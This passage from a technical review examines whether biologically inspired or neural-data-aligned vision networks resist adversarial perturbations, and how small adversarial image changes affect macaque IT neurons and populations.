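| Without the V1 stage | 51.8 | 42.7 | 71.6 |

Without any simulated V1 (the last row), the network lost only 2 points under attack and did slightly better on corrupted and clean images. A few noisy center-surround filters therefore protect a network about as well as 512 noisy Gabor filters with parameters from macaque V1. The large drop without parvocellular cells is mostly a loss of general ability, since the network then receives no color. Its accuracy under attack stays at about 77% of its clean accuracy. Among the other changes, removing the early noise hurt most, even though the researchers increased the noise in the V1 stage to compensate. They did not test a version with no noise at all, which would have shown how much the added stages contribute by themselves.

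Versions that resembled V1 more closely were not consistently more robust. EVNet explains slightly less of the variance in V1 recordings than VOneNet does (0.364 against 0.375), but it is more robust. It scores higher than VOneNet (0.826 against 0.754) on a different Brain-Score test, which compares the distributions of 22 response properties, such as receptive-field size and suppression by the surround, with those of real V1 neurons. Removing EVNet's magnocellular cells lowers this score to 0.763, close to VOneNet's, but does not change accuracy under attack.

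## Networks trained to match neural recordings

Researchers who simulate V1 by hand must decide which of its properties to copy, and nobody knows enough about V4 or IT to simulate them this way. Neural alignment training avoids this problem by having the network learn from neural recordings directly. A network with an ordinary architecture is trained both to classify images and to respond to them in a way that resembles recordings from a brain. Several groups report that this makes networks more robust. It is much harder to show that the improvement comes from the brain data, because almost any second task, even matching scrambled recordings, changes what a network learns.

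### One loss for two tasks

The training loss has two parts:

total loss = L_task + λ · D(layer, recordings)

L_task is the usual classification loss. D measures how much the responses of one layer differ from the recorded responses to the same images, and the weight λ sets how much this difference counts. Each training step combines two sets of images:

1. Run a batch of labeled photographs through the network and compute L_task.
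2. Run a batch of the images that the animal saw through the same network, and read out the chosen layer.
3. Compare these activations with the recordings to get D.
4. Add the two parts and update the weights to lower the sum.

No step involves an adversarial perturbation, so any robustness is a side effect.

*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) compared a network with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of images evoke similar responses in the network and in IT.

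Let X hold the network's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the recordings, with a column for each neural site. Subtract the mean from every column. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then have one entry for every pair of images. An entry is positive if the two images shift the responses away from their average in the same direction, and negative if they shift them in opposite directions. In its simplest form,

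CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over all pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and D can be 1 − CKA.

Suppose the images are two dogs and a truck, and a single neural site gives centered responses of 1, 1 and −2. The site separates the dogs from the truck but doesn't distinguish between the dogs. Unit A of the network responds exactly like the site. Unit B responds only to the difference between the dogs.

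| Network | Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ | Σ Kᵢⱼ² | Σ Lᵢⱼ² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: (1, 1, −2) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |
| A with a weak B: (1, −1, 0) | 36 | 40 | 36 | 0.95 |
| A with a strong B: (3, −3, 0) | 36 | 360 | 36 | 0.32 |

An encoding model would predict the site perfectly in all three cases, because the regression could give unit B a weight of zero. CKA falls as B gets stronger, so training to increase CKA weakens features that the neurons lack. This is one way alignment could make a network robust, since an attacker can exploit any feature the network responds to strongly. However, the loss only compares responses to ordinary images, so it doesn't directly limit how much a small adversarial perturbation can change the responses.

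### Early studies with V1

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) were among the first to try the idea, with recordings from mouse V1. The recordings were too noisy to use directly, so they first trained a separate network to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions as the target. They then trained ResNets to classify small grayscale photographs while matching this target. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, who later re-examined the method, write the penalty as

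D = Σ [ arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of V1) ]²

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the responses to images i and j. It is 1 if the two response patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

The arctanh function gives errors on very similar pairs more weight. If V1 has a similarity of 0.9 for some pair and the network has 0.8, the penalty is about 0.14. If the values are 0.1 and 0, it is only 0.01. Reducing errors on similar pairs therefore lowers the penalty most. The network's similarity is a weighted average over several layers, and training adjusts the weights, so it can also affect which layers match V1.

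The resulting networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on images with random noise and on adversarially perturbed images.

*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes the two studies that came next. Federer and colleagues (2020) used CORnet-Z, a shallow network whose blocks of layers correspond to visual areas, and matched its V1 block to V1 recordings. The network classified objects more accurately and was less affected by label corruption, in which some training images have the wrong label. When they matched the V1 data to middle or late layers instead, the network did worse than one trained without neural data.

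Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-19 to classify images from Tiny ImageNet and to predict responses in macaque V1. The network became more robust to 9 of 14 types of image corruption, and the benefit grew steadily as they added neural data. This trend may mean that the content of the recordings matters, but it could also arise because a network trained on more recordings sees more images and gets more practice at predicting neural responses.

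### Matching IT in macaques

IT is a more natural target than V1 for robust object recognition because it represents objects much more directly. Dapello, Kar and colleagues therefore aligned a late stage of the network with IT, training on recordings from three of their six macaques and testing on the other three.

Jain and colleagues report that they started with CORnet-S, which is deeper than CORnet-Z and had already learned to classify ImageNet images. The monkeys had viewed computer-generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces.

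A network could lower its alignment loss by fitting the peculiarities of the particular neurons that were recorded. Testing on held-out animals checks for this. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* reports that the aligned network fit IT better than a similar network without neural training, even for new images and in a monkey whose data it had never trained on. At least part of what it learned must therefore be common to different monkeys. Before this result, it was unclear whether the recordings that laboratories can collect today were enough to improve a network at all.

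The aligned network also made more human-like mistakes. It tended to get right the images that people classify correctly and to fail on those that people find hard. Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained 30 networks with varying similarity to IT, and the more IT-like ones agreed more closely with human behavior. This correlation is more informative than the one between robustness and V1 predictivity across published networks, because the researchers deliberately varied the similarity to IT.

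Adversarial robustness improved too, under projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget of 1/1020. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps some of its accuracy at this budget, so the result shows that alignment improved robustness but provides little evidence about the larger budgets used to judge defenses. James DiCarlo, who led the work, told MIT News that stronger attacks could still fool the network, and that they can fool people as well.

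Dapello, Kar and colleagues found that the gains carried over to images with different statistics but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. This counts against the idea that training on any second task would have produced the same gains, because such a generic benefit should have extended to every category.

This result is not conclusive, though. IT responses carry information about which object the animal is looking at, so training a network to match them also gives it extra training in separating the ten object categories. Category labels for the same images would provide some of that training without neural recordings. The closer match to human errors is harder to explain this way, because the label is the same whether a bear is easy or difficult to recognize.

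### Matching V1, V4 and IT together

In June 2026, Jain and colleagues tested whether matching several visual areas improves robustness more than matching one. They aligned three blocks of CORnet-Z with macaque V1, V4 and IT while the network learned to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The V1 data came from Cadena and colleagues' 166 neurons. The V4 and IT data were responses to 3,200 images, recorded at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They tested the network on CIFAR-100-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with 19 types of corruption. The study included no adversarial attacks, so its results concern robustness only in the broader sense.

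Jain and colleagues compared three alignment losses. For all three, they first passed the network's activations and the recordings through two small trainable networks, which reduced each to ten numbers per image.

- Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA), the standard choice in earlier work, looks for combinations of the two sets of numbers that correlate as strongly as possible.
- InfoNCE makes the network's numbers for an image more similar to the recording for that image than to the recordings for other images in the batch.
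- VICReg pulls the two sets of numbers together for each image. Two further terms keep each number varying from image to image and keep different numbers from duplicating one another.

The researchers trained every version ten times from different random seeds. Each aligned network started with the same weights as an unaligned partner and was trained on the images in the same order, so they could test the differences within pairs.

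DCCA was used to align the network with V1 alone, V4 alone, IT alone and all three together. Each of the four aligned versions was compared with the unaligned network on 19 types of corruption, for a total of 76 comparisons. Only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Both came from aligning with IT alone, one on pixelated images and the other on JPEG compression.

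With all three areas, VICReg improved accuracy on images with low contrast, altered color saturation, fog and frost. InfoNCE helped only with low contrast, although the paper's abstract lists two improvements for it. The VICReg result for contrast was very consistent across seeds (t(9) = 7.2), but the t-value doesn't measure the size of the gain. Training on neural recordings and building V1 by hand also seem to help with different things, since the hand-built V1 of VOneNets considerably reduced accuracy on images with fog and low contrast.

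The study's evidence for matching several areas is weaker than its title suggests. Jain and colleagues compared matching one area with matching all three only under DCCA, the loss that worked worst. The benefit of VICReg might therefore come from matching a single area, such as IT. They also compared each loss only with the unaligned network, not with the other losses, so VICReg's four successes against InfoNCE's one don't establish that VICReg is better.

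It is also unclear whether the networks became more like cortex at all. Training used all of the neural data, leaving none to test the fit on new images. Much of the match could have come from the small trainable networks between the layer and the recordings rather than from the layer itself.

Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ so much from those for IT in CORnet-S. Their network was shallower, had no ImageNet training, and classified only about 45% of the clean test images correctly. The alignment measure and the images also differed. The earlier recordings covered only ten categories, which may have given the network a more consistent target.

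### Matching seven areas of the human brain

Shao and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a network's robustness depends on which brain area it is trained to match. They used a form of alignment training they call neural guidance to produce the seven brain-matched networks whose frequency preferences they analyzed. The areas run from V1, V2 and V4 to higher areas on the underside and outer side of the brain, ending with TO, a temporal-occipital area. Networks matched to areas later in this sequence were more resistant to adversarial attacks.

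This comparison is useful because every network gets a second task of the same type, based on the same kind of brain response. If a second task helped a network merely by giving it more to learn, there would be no obvious reason for the benefit to follow the anatomical order of the brain areas. This pattern could still reflect something other than the features each area encodes. For example, scans might be noisier in some areas, making those targets harder to learn.

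Shao and colleagues also trained four kinds of control network. One had no guidance, and one learned to match randomly generated signals. The other two learned to match shuffled responses from V1 or TO, so that the network's response to one image had to match the brain's response to a different image. The guided networks were consistently more robust than all the controls. Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from information in the visual areas and not from generic effects of regularization or noise.

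### What shuffling can and cannot show

Shuffling is a good control because it removes only the link between each image and its response. The loss still uses the same recordings, with the same averages, spread and correlations between neurons. If a network trained on shuffled data does as well as one trained on the original data, its performance didn't depend on which response belonged to which image.

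Federer and colleagues found that training a network to match V1 recordings improved its accuracy and its tolerance of wrong labels. These improvements remained when they shuffled the recordings or replaced them with random numbers that had similar statistics. The network therefore benefited from matching V1-like numbers even when those numbers were unrelated to the pictures.

Jain and colleagues ran the shuffled control for all three of their losses. Shuffling made no difference with InfoNCE. With VICReg, it significantly lowered accuracy on 9 of the 19 corruptions, including low contrast, fog and frost. With DCCA, it caused large drops in accuracy on every corruption.

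DCCA with the real recordings had not improved on the unaligned network when all three areas were matched, so its sensitivity to shuffling shows that the wrong responses do harm, not that the right ones help. Forcing a network to match responses to other images gives it an arbitrary task that can interfere with classification. A shuffled control is therefore informative only when the network trained on real recordings also outperforms one trained without neural data. VICReg with the real recordings outperformed both the shuffled control and the unaligned network on contrast, fog and frost, and these results are the best evidence in the study that the recordings contributed something.

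The form of the losses may explain part of this pattern. Two of the three terms in VICReg don't depend on which recording goes with which image, so shuffling the pairs should remove only part of the effect. The result for InfoNCE is more puzzling, because that loss is based entirely on matching pairs. Perhaps the benefit came from learning to tell the images apart, which a network has to do to match any set of pairs, even arbitrary ones.

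### Replacing V1 with pixels

A network that outperforms its shuffled control may still have gained nothing that required neural recordings. Shuffling removes the entire relationship between the responses and the images, including any part that could be computed from the images alone. For example, two photographs with the same layout of light and dark will produce similar responses in V1, but their similarity can also be measured directly from their pixels.

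For each pair of images in the mouse data of Li, Brendel and colleagues, Attias and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of the raw pixels with the similarity of the predicted V1 responses. The two measures correlated at 0.83, so they share about 69% of their variance. Attias and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks with the original loss, but replaced the V1 similarities with pixel similarities.

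The networks became somewhat more robust to random noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves step by step toward the original. They were no more robust to transferred perturbations, which the researchers computed for an ordinary network and then applied to the trained ones. Up to this point, the V1 target seemed to contain something useful that the pixels lacked.

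Attias and colleagues then simplified the pixel target, in most experiments setting it to 1 for image pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others. Networks trained on these targets were as robust to random noise and the Boundary Attack as those trained on V1 similarities, and they now resisted transferred perturbations better than ordinary networks did.

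The thresholded target contains less information than the pixel similarities and no mouse data, so its advantage must come from its shape. It trains the network to respond almost identically to two images that share a coarse layout, as if one were a slightly perturbed copy of the other. The network therefore learns to ignore large differences. When images are normalized to length 1, two with a similarity of 0.8 are √(2 − 2 · 0.8), or 0.63, apart. The V1 similarities may have worked for a related reason, since they covered a wider range than the pixel similarities.

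Neither the V1-trained nor the pixel-trained networks were robust to SimBA, an attack that changes the image along one coordinate at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. This shared weakness suggests that the networks may not have learned very different things from the two targets. The pixel-trained networks also shifted toward low spatial frequencies, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues had found for networks trained on neural data.

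Attias and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, using ImageNet pictures for the similarity targets. In these networks, the learned layer weights were 0.62 for the first convolutional layer, 0.38 for the fifth and zero for the deeper ones. This fits Federer and colleagues' finding that V1 data help only in the early layers.

A serious weakness of these tests is that they used only black-box attacks, in which the attacker could query the network but did not know its weights. A transferred perturbation may fail just because the new network has different weak spots from the ordinary one. Attias and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack for only 50 steps in most tests, compared with 10,000 when they analyzed the frequencies of the perturbations, so the shorter runs probably missed much smaller perturbations that would have worked. Pixels can replace mouse V1 for the kinds of robustness they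 measured, but a white-box attack might still reveal a difference between the two.

### Why the controls disagree

| Recordings | Replacement | What the researchers measured | Result with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Shuffled recordings, or random data with similar statistics | Clean accuracy, tolerance of wrong labels | Similar gain |
| Mouse V1 | Random representations | Noise and attacks | Much smaller gain |
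| Mouse V1 | Thresholded pixel similarities | Noise and black-box attacks | Similar gain |
| Human V1 or TO | Shuffled responses | Attacks | No gain |
| Macaque V1, V4 and IT, with VICReg | Shuffled recordings | Corruptions | Worse on 9 of 19 |

Federer and colleagues found that shuffled recordings work as well as real ones, while Shao and colleagues found that they don't work at all. The choice of brain area probably explains part of this difference. Federer and colleagues used V1, whose responses are close to the pixels and vary with every small eye movement, while Shao and colleagues got their largest gains from higher areas. But brain area can't be the whole explanation, because the networks guided by human V1 also did better than the controls.

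The difference in what they measured seems more important. A network trained on wrong labels does badly if it memorizes them. Almost any demanding second task makes memorizing harder, and it matters little whether the task is meaningful. An adversarial attack exploits the directions in image space to which the network is most sensitive. Training on random targets does not push the network to become less sensitive in those directions, whereas training on targets that depend on the images might.

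The mouse experiments support this explanation. Li, Brendel and colleagues also used recordings from V1, but they measured robustness to noise and adversarial attacks. Random representations and features from an ordinary trained VGG network both improved robustness substantially less than the recordings did, so a target is not necessarily good just because it depends on the images.

Other differences between the studies make this explanation uncertain. Electrodes record single neurons or small groups, while a human brain scan averages over many neurons in each small volume of tissue. With only a few noisy neurons, the real responses may be so unreliable that shuffling them removes little information. Measuring both tolerance of wrong labels and resistance to attacks in the same networks would show whether the choice of outcome explains the studies' different results.

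The pixel result also limits what we can conclude from neural guidance, because none of the four controls that Shao and colleagues list preserves the structure of the images without using neural data. Raw pixels probably don't explain TO's advantage over V1, since responses in higher areas resemble pixels less. Object categories are a more likely explanation. If TO responds similarly to two dogs and differently to a truck, a target made from category labels, or from another network's late layers, might give the same advantage.

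### Separating the brain from the images

To show that the brain data matter, researchers would need to compare recordings with the best targets they can compute without brain data. For V1, these include thresholded pixel similarities and the outputs of Gabor filters. For IT and the higher human areas, they include category labels for the same pictures and the similarities in a standard network. Each target needs its own search for the best weight λ, because a weight that suits the recordings may be too strong or too weak for the alternative. Attias and colleagues needed a threshold as well as a weight before pixel similarities performed as well as the V1 target, so tuning the weight alone would have favored the mouse recordings.

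A more direct approach would be to subtract whatever pixel similarity predicts from the training target. In the mouse data, this would leave about 31% of the variance in V1 similarity. Some of that remainder is error in the model that predicted the responses, and some may reflect processing in V1 that pixel similarity doesn't capture. If training on the remainder alone made a network more robust, and training on a shuffled remainder had no effect, pixel similarity could not explain the improvement. The same method would work for IT, after subtracting whatever the category labels predict.

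The attacks would also have to be stronger. Dapello, Kar and colleagues used a white-box attack, but with a very small perturbation budget. Their networks differ in accuracy at that budget but would all fail at 4/255. The black-box attacks on the pixel-trained networks are less demanding because the attacker has no access to the network's weights. Running AutoAttack at several budgets on networks trained with neural targets, with image-based targets and with no second target would make the results comparable with each other and with adversarial training.

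Finally, the gain in robustness should depend on how brain-like the network becomes on data it hasn't seen. The 30 networks aligned with IT come closest to testing this, because the researchers scored them on animals not used in training. The evidence would be stronger if cleaner recordings, with more repeats of the same images, produced more robust networks than noisy recordings of the same neurons. That comparison would change only the accuracy of the neural data, while keeping the number of images, the number of neurons and the second task the same.

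## Attacking neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex

Researchers who compare networks with cortex, or train networks to imitate it, often assume that neurons withstand adversarial perturbations. To test this assumption, an experimenter has to find the small change to an image that most affects a particular neuron's response, then show the animal the altered image.

Adding random noise to photographs is a poor substitute. Suppose that, close to one image, a neuron's response changes linearly with the pixel values, so that a perturbation δ changes it by g · δ, where g is the gradient. Within an l2 budget ε, the best perturbation points along g and changes the response by ε‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same size typically changes it by only

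ε‖g‖ / √d

where d is the number of values in the image. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388. An attacker who knows the gradient therefore does about 388 times better than one who guesses, and no recording session is long enough to make up the difference by luck. The experiments below get the gradient from a model of the neuron.

### Making one category look like another

Yuan and colleagues (2020, revised in 2022) made one of the first attempts. They altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise patterns to make viewers mistake each one for a category chosen in advance. They then recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys and asked people to categorize the same pictures. Several of their methods changed how primates categorized the pictures, with much smaller image changes than untargeted noise needed.

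The image changes used by Yuan and colleagues were still large by the standards of machine learning. Guo and colleagues put them at 21.4 to 43 in l2 norm, which is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 14 to 28 of the 255 brightness steps. People can see such changes clearly. Guo and colleagues also cite Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that an l2 budget above 20 is enough to change what people see by pasting in an object from the other category, without any model of the brain. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues therefore shows that targeted changes can affect both neurons and people, but it leaves open whether neurons react to changes that people barely notice.

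### A sensitivity measure for both neurons and network units

Guo and colleagues worked with l2 budgets of 10 and below. For a neural site i and an image x, they define adversarial sensitivity as the largest change in the response that any perturbation within the budget can produce:

sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ < ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|

Here rᵢ is the site's response. Averaging over photographs from ImageNet gives sᵢ(ε). Neurons respond in spikes per second and network units in arbitrary numbers, so the researchers divide by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unperturbed photographs:

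normalized sensitivity = sᵢ(ε) / σᵢ

If a site's responses to photographs have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations change its response by 20 spikes per second on average, its normalized sensitivity is 0.5. Swapping one photograph for another chosen at random would change the response by about 1.1 on this scale, on average, if the responses followed a normal distribution. A site with a sensitivity near 1 thus reacts almost as much to a faint perturbation as to a different photograph.

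### Six days of attacking and refitting

The maximum in this definition is out of reach for a real neuron, so the group searched for the best perturbations it could find with a model that it kept improving. It began by choosing a starting point. The researchers compared layers of ResNet-50s that had different adversarial training budgets, using three criteria:

- how similar the layer was to IT by centered kernel alignment
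- how well it predicted IT responses to new photographs through a fitted linear map
- how strongly perturbations aimed at the layer moved IT neurons, with no fitted map between the two.

All three criteria selected the first block of the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 2. The perturbation test separated the candidates most clearly. This is some evidence, from a single architecture, that robust training can help a network match IT. Qian and colleagues did not find such a benefit with their measure.

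A linear map from this layer to one site would normally need about 100,000 weights, because the layer has 2,048 channels at 49 positions. The researchers instead gave each site one weight per channel and one per position, and multiplied the two, which leaves about 2,100 numbers to fit. They set these at random on the first day and then repeated the following cycle:

1. Take a new batch of photographs. The first day's batch had 1,000, one from each ImageNet category.
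2. For each site, search for a perturbation with projected gradient descent on the model. Run the search once to push the predicted response as high as possible and once to push it as low as possible, and keep the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
3. Show the clean and perturbed images to the monkey in random order, each at least twice, in a session of about five hours.
4. Retrain the whole model, including the network's own weights, on the recorded responses to both kinds of image.
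5. Use the new model to attack a new batch the next day.

The fourth step is the most important. Gradient descent exploits any error in a model, so the first perturbations it finds tend to affect the model much more strongly than the neuron. Each failed attack became training data that corrected this error, which a model fitted only to photographs would have kept. The method is a form of adversarial training that uses recordings from the monkey instead of category labels.

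The attacks improved over the six days. At a budget of 1, the measured effect on the neurons was 2.7 times as large on the last day as on the second, while the data for fitting the model grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000. The group reports the last day's measurements, which used 42 photographs per site at each budget. A clean image and its perturbed version appeared about 25 minutes apart on average, so the difference in responses is unlikely to come from the neurons adapting to a picture they had just responded to.

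### Why the measurement is a lower bound

A perturbation found using the model may not be the most damaging one, because the model may predict the site's responses incorrectly. The site's true sensitivity is therefore at least as high as the measured sensitivity, apart from sampling error.

Measurement noise could have spoiled this argument. Suppose that random variation gives the difference between two presentations a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second. The average absolute difference is then about 8 even when the perturbation has no effect. Guo and colleagues avoided this by multiplying each measured change by the direction that the previous day's model had predicted:

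estimate = average over images of (predicted sign × measured change)

Random noise is as likely to shift the response in the predicted direction as in the opposite one, so it averages out. Wrong predictions make the estimate too low. Suppose the perturbations change a site's true response by 20 on each of ten images, and the model predicts the direction correctly on nine. The estimate is then (9 × 20 − 20) / 10, or 16, instead of 20.

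For the network units, the researchers had exact gradients and searched much harder, for example by starting with twice the permitted budget and then shrinking it. They conclude that better experiments on the same sites could only strengthen their result. This is nearly right, but the figure for the networks is also a lower bound, because projected gradient descent can miss the worst perturbation. Since the search on the networks was so much more thorough, the gap between the measured figure and the true worst case is probably much smaller for the networks than for the neurons.

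### IT sites compared with network units

The recordings came from 21 sites in one monkey. The group compared them with units in the last layer before the classifier of three networks: a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and a robust Wide ResNet-50-4, which has more channels. Both robust networks were trained with an l2 perturbation budget of 3.

Perturbations changed the responses of units in the standard network by more than ten times the spread of their responses to clean photographs. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the common belief that primate vision is more robust than an ordinary network. However, the units in both robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Since the measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound, better attacks could reveal a larger difference.

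The effect grew significantly at all 21 sites as the budget rose from 1 to 10, so a few unusual sites do not account for the average. Guo and colleagues also repeated the measurement at three sites with 100 photographs, presenting each image ten times, and found the same growth for most individual photographs. Effective perturbations therefore seem to exist close to almost any picture.

Adding random Gaussian noise or blending the photograph slightly with a picture from another category required no model, but both methods worked much less well. The researchers scored them with a measure that can only overstate the average effect, and the model's perturbations still had significantly larger effects. This difference probably explains why nobody had noticed the sensitivity before. In earlier experiments, researchers changed an object's position, size or context, or scrambled the picture, but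 did not search for the most disruptive small change to a particular image.

### Losing a category preference

Neuroscientists have long described IT sites by the kinds of object that excite them most. Guo and colleagues tested how stable these preferences are. They used responses to clean photographs to find each site's most and least preferred ImageNet categories. They then perturbed pictures from the least preferred category, which was dogs for one site, to raise the site's response.

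A small perturbation was enough to make the site respond to a non-preferred picture as strongly as it normally did to its preferred ones. The paper's main text gives the average budget required as slightly above 2.5, but a figure caption gives it as 4.0 ± 1.6 and lists 2.5 only for the example site. Both budgets are small, since 2.5 corresponds to changing every value in the image by about 1.6 brightness steps, and 4.0 to about 2.6.

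At a budget of 10, the perturbed pictures drove the sites well past their normal preference:

| Pictures shown (17 sites) | Average response, spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Clean, from the most preferred categories | 216 ± 60 |
| From non-preferred categories, perturbed with an l2 budget of 10 | 310 ± 60 |

The perturbed pictures usually didn't come to resemble the site's preferred category. If a site were a face detector, for example, one would expect the strongest perturbations to add something face-like to the picture of the dog. The result suggests that a site's category preference describes its average behavior over photographs, and can be badly wrong for images that differ only slightly from any one of them. Even neuroscientists who no longer saw single IT neurons as object detectors often treated a neuron's ranking of categories as stable.

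### Whether people can see the perturbations

A separate online experiment tested whether people could detect the changes. Fifty people completed about 138,000 trials. In each trial, they saw two images for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of gray, and reported whether the images were identical. Half of the trials paired a clean image with its perturbed version and half repeated the same image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

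At a budget of 1, people were right 51% of the time. They scored 97.4% on occasional trials that showed two different photographs, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result. The sites still responded measurably at this budget, which is smaller than the change from turning one pixel from black to white.

The 51% applies to the smallest perturbations, which also had the smallest effects on the neurons. It doesn't show that people would miss the perturbations that reversed a site's preference, which were two and a half to four times as large, let alone those with a budget of 10. People also saw the images only briefly, on their own screens, and might do better if they could study the two images side by side for as long as they liked. The short exposure is still reasonable for a comparison with the monkey, which also saw each image for 100 milliseconds.

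### How much the comparison can bear

The finding that faint perturbations change the responses of IT sites is solid for the sites recorded. It is less certain that these sites are slightly more sensitive than robust units, because that result depends on several choices about what to compare.

Twenty-one sites in one animal is a small sample. IT has roughly 10 million neurons, and an array samples only a few square millimeters of it. The sites also share the animal's training, its health, and any peculiarity of its visual system. A "slight" difference from two networks could easily disappear or reverse in another monkey. The difference from the standard ResNet-50, a factor of about ten, is more likely to hold in other animals.

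The choice of networks matters just as much. A ResNet-50's units would presumably be more sensitive if it were trained with a smaller budget and less sensitive with a larger one, so "as robust as a robust network" means as robust as a network with an l2 training budget of about 3. The group compared IT with the layer just before the classifier, which averages the features over all positions in the image. But it had found that an earlier layer matched IT best, and the result might have been different for units in that layer.

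Dividing each change in response by the unit's standard deviation across photographs puts neurons and network units on one scale, but it also makes more selective units look more sensitive. Suppose two units can respond only at 0 or 10. One responds at 10 to half of all photographs, so its standard deviation is 5. The other responds at 10 to a tenth of them, so its standard deviation is 3. A perturbation that switches both from 0 to 10 moves the first by 2 standard deviations and the second by 3.3. If IT sites and robust units differ in selectivity, part of the difference in their measured sensitivity may come from that.

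Each electrode probably recorded several neurons, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Suppose a site sums the responses of k neurons that prefer unrelated images and are sensitive to unrelated perturbations. The spread of the summed response is √k times that of one neuron. Under an l2 budget, the largest change an attack can make to the sum is also √k times as large, because k perpendicular gradients of equal length add up to a vector √k times as long. The ratio of the largest change to the spread is therefore the same for the site as for one neuron. But neighboring neurons often have related preferences or sensitivities. If they share more of their sensitivity to perturbations than of their preferences among photographs, pooling makes the site look more sensitive than its neurons are, and in the opposite case it makes the site look less sensitive.

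The responses also came from a short window that ended 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. Signals from other areas, or from within IT, could correct the response later. A network such as ResNet-50 has no such later stage, so the comparison is fair for the first wave of activity in IT but may underestimate how robust IT is when it has more time to process the image.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from a single site to a whole visual system. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time and never measured a decision based on many sites. A perturbation that shifts one site by a full standard deviation could leave a decision based on hundreds of sites almost unchanged if the other sites do not shift too. A published comment on the paper accepted the main experiment but disputed its interpretation.

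### Moving a population in a chosen direction

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, measured what happens to the other sites. They ran six experiments in three monkeys. They aimed to control neural activity rather than test robustness. They wanted to push the activity of a small population of IT sites in a chosen direction while otherwise changing it as little as possible.

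Think of the responses of n sites to one image as a point in a space with n dimensions. A perturbation moves the point by some vector Δ. If û is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the intended change is the part of Δ that lies along it:

intended change = Δ · û

The rest of Δ is a side effect. Its length tends to grow with the number of sites, so the researchers divide it by √(n − 1) to make it comparable with the intended change:

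unintended change = ‖Δ − (Δ · û) û‖ / √(n − 1)

For example, suppose the goal is to excite only the first of three sites. If the perturbation changes their responses by 3, 0.6 and −0.8, the intended change is 3. The side effect has length √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and dividing by √2 gives 0.71.

Recording sites differ in their response range, and their responses often rise and fall together. Gaziv and colleagues therefore first transformed the responses so that every dimension had a standard deviation of 1 across natural images and no two dimensions were correlated. In these units, 4 standard deviations cover roughly a site's whole normal range.

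Each experiment took two days. On the first, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each. Overnight, the researchers fitted a model to the recordings from about ten reliable sites. They used the same layer of the same kind of robust ResNet-50 that Guo's group had selected. They then computed perturbations for new photographs by gradient descent on

loss = (1 − intended change / 1,000)² + 10⁶ · max(0, unintended change − b)

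The target of 1,000 is unreachable, so the first term always rewards a larger intended change. The second term heavily penalizes any predicted side effect above the limit b, which was between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. On the second day, the experimenters showed the clean and perturbed images to the same animal, typically 40 times each.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers tried to excite one site out of seven, using 50 photographs. They did this for three different sites:

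| Target | Range of responses to clean images (spikes per second) | Average response to perturbed images | Average shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| Site 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| Site 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5 |

The first two sites responded more strongly on average than they had to any clean image. The third came close to the top of its normal range. Each site's response changed strongly only when that site was the target, and the other sites mostly stayed near their normal responses.

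Four more experiments tested directions involving up to five of ten sites. The average intended shift was 2.7 standard deviations, about two-thirds of a site's normal range. For single images, this shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. The side effects pointed in different directions for different images, so averaging over images partly canceled them and raised the ratio to 4.9. A brain area that adds up IT activity over a second or two of viewing might therefore receive a cleaner signal than any single image provides.

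The average of 2.7 is probably higher than one could achieve in a typical direction. In three of the four experiments, the researchers tested the eight directions with the largest shifts predicted by the model and the two with the smallest. The fourth sampled evenly from the whole range. The researchers also concentrated on raising activity, because their preliminary work suggested lowering it was harder.

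### Why the model promised too much

The directions in which the model predicted large shifts were mostly those in which the monkeys' neurons shifted most, but the model overestimated the size of the shifts. It also underestimated the side effects. The researchers had limited the predicted side effects to half a standard deviation or less, but the actual ones were about 1 standard deviation for single images.

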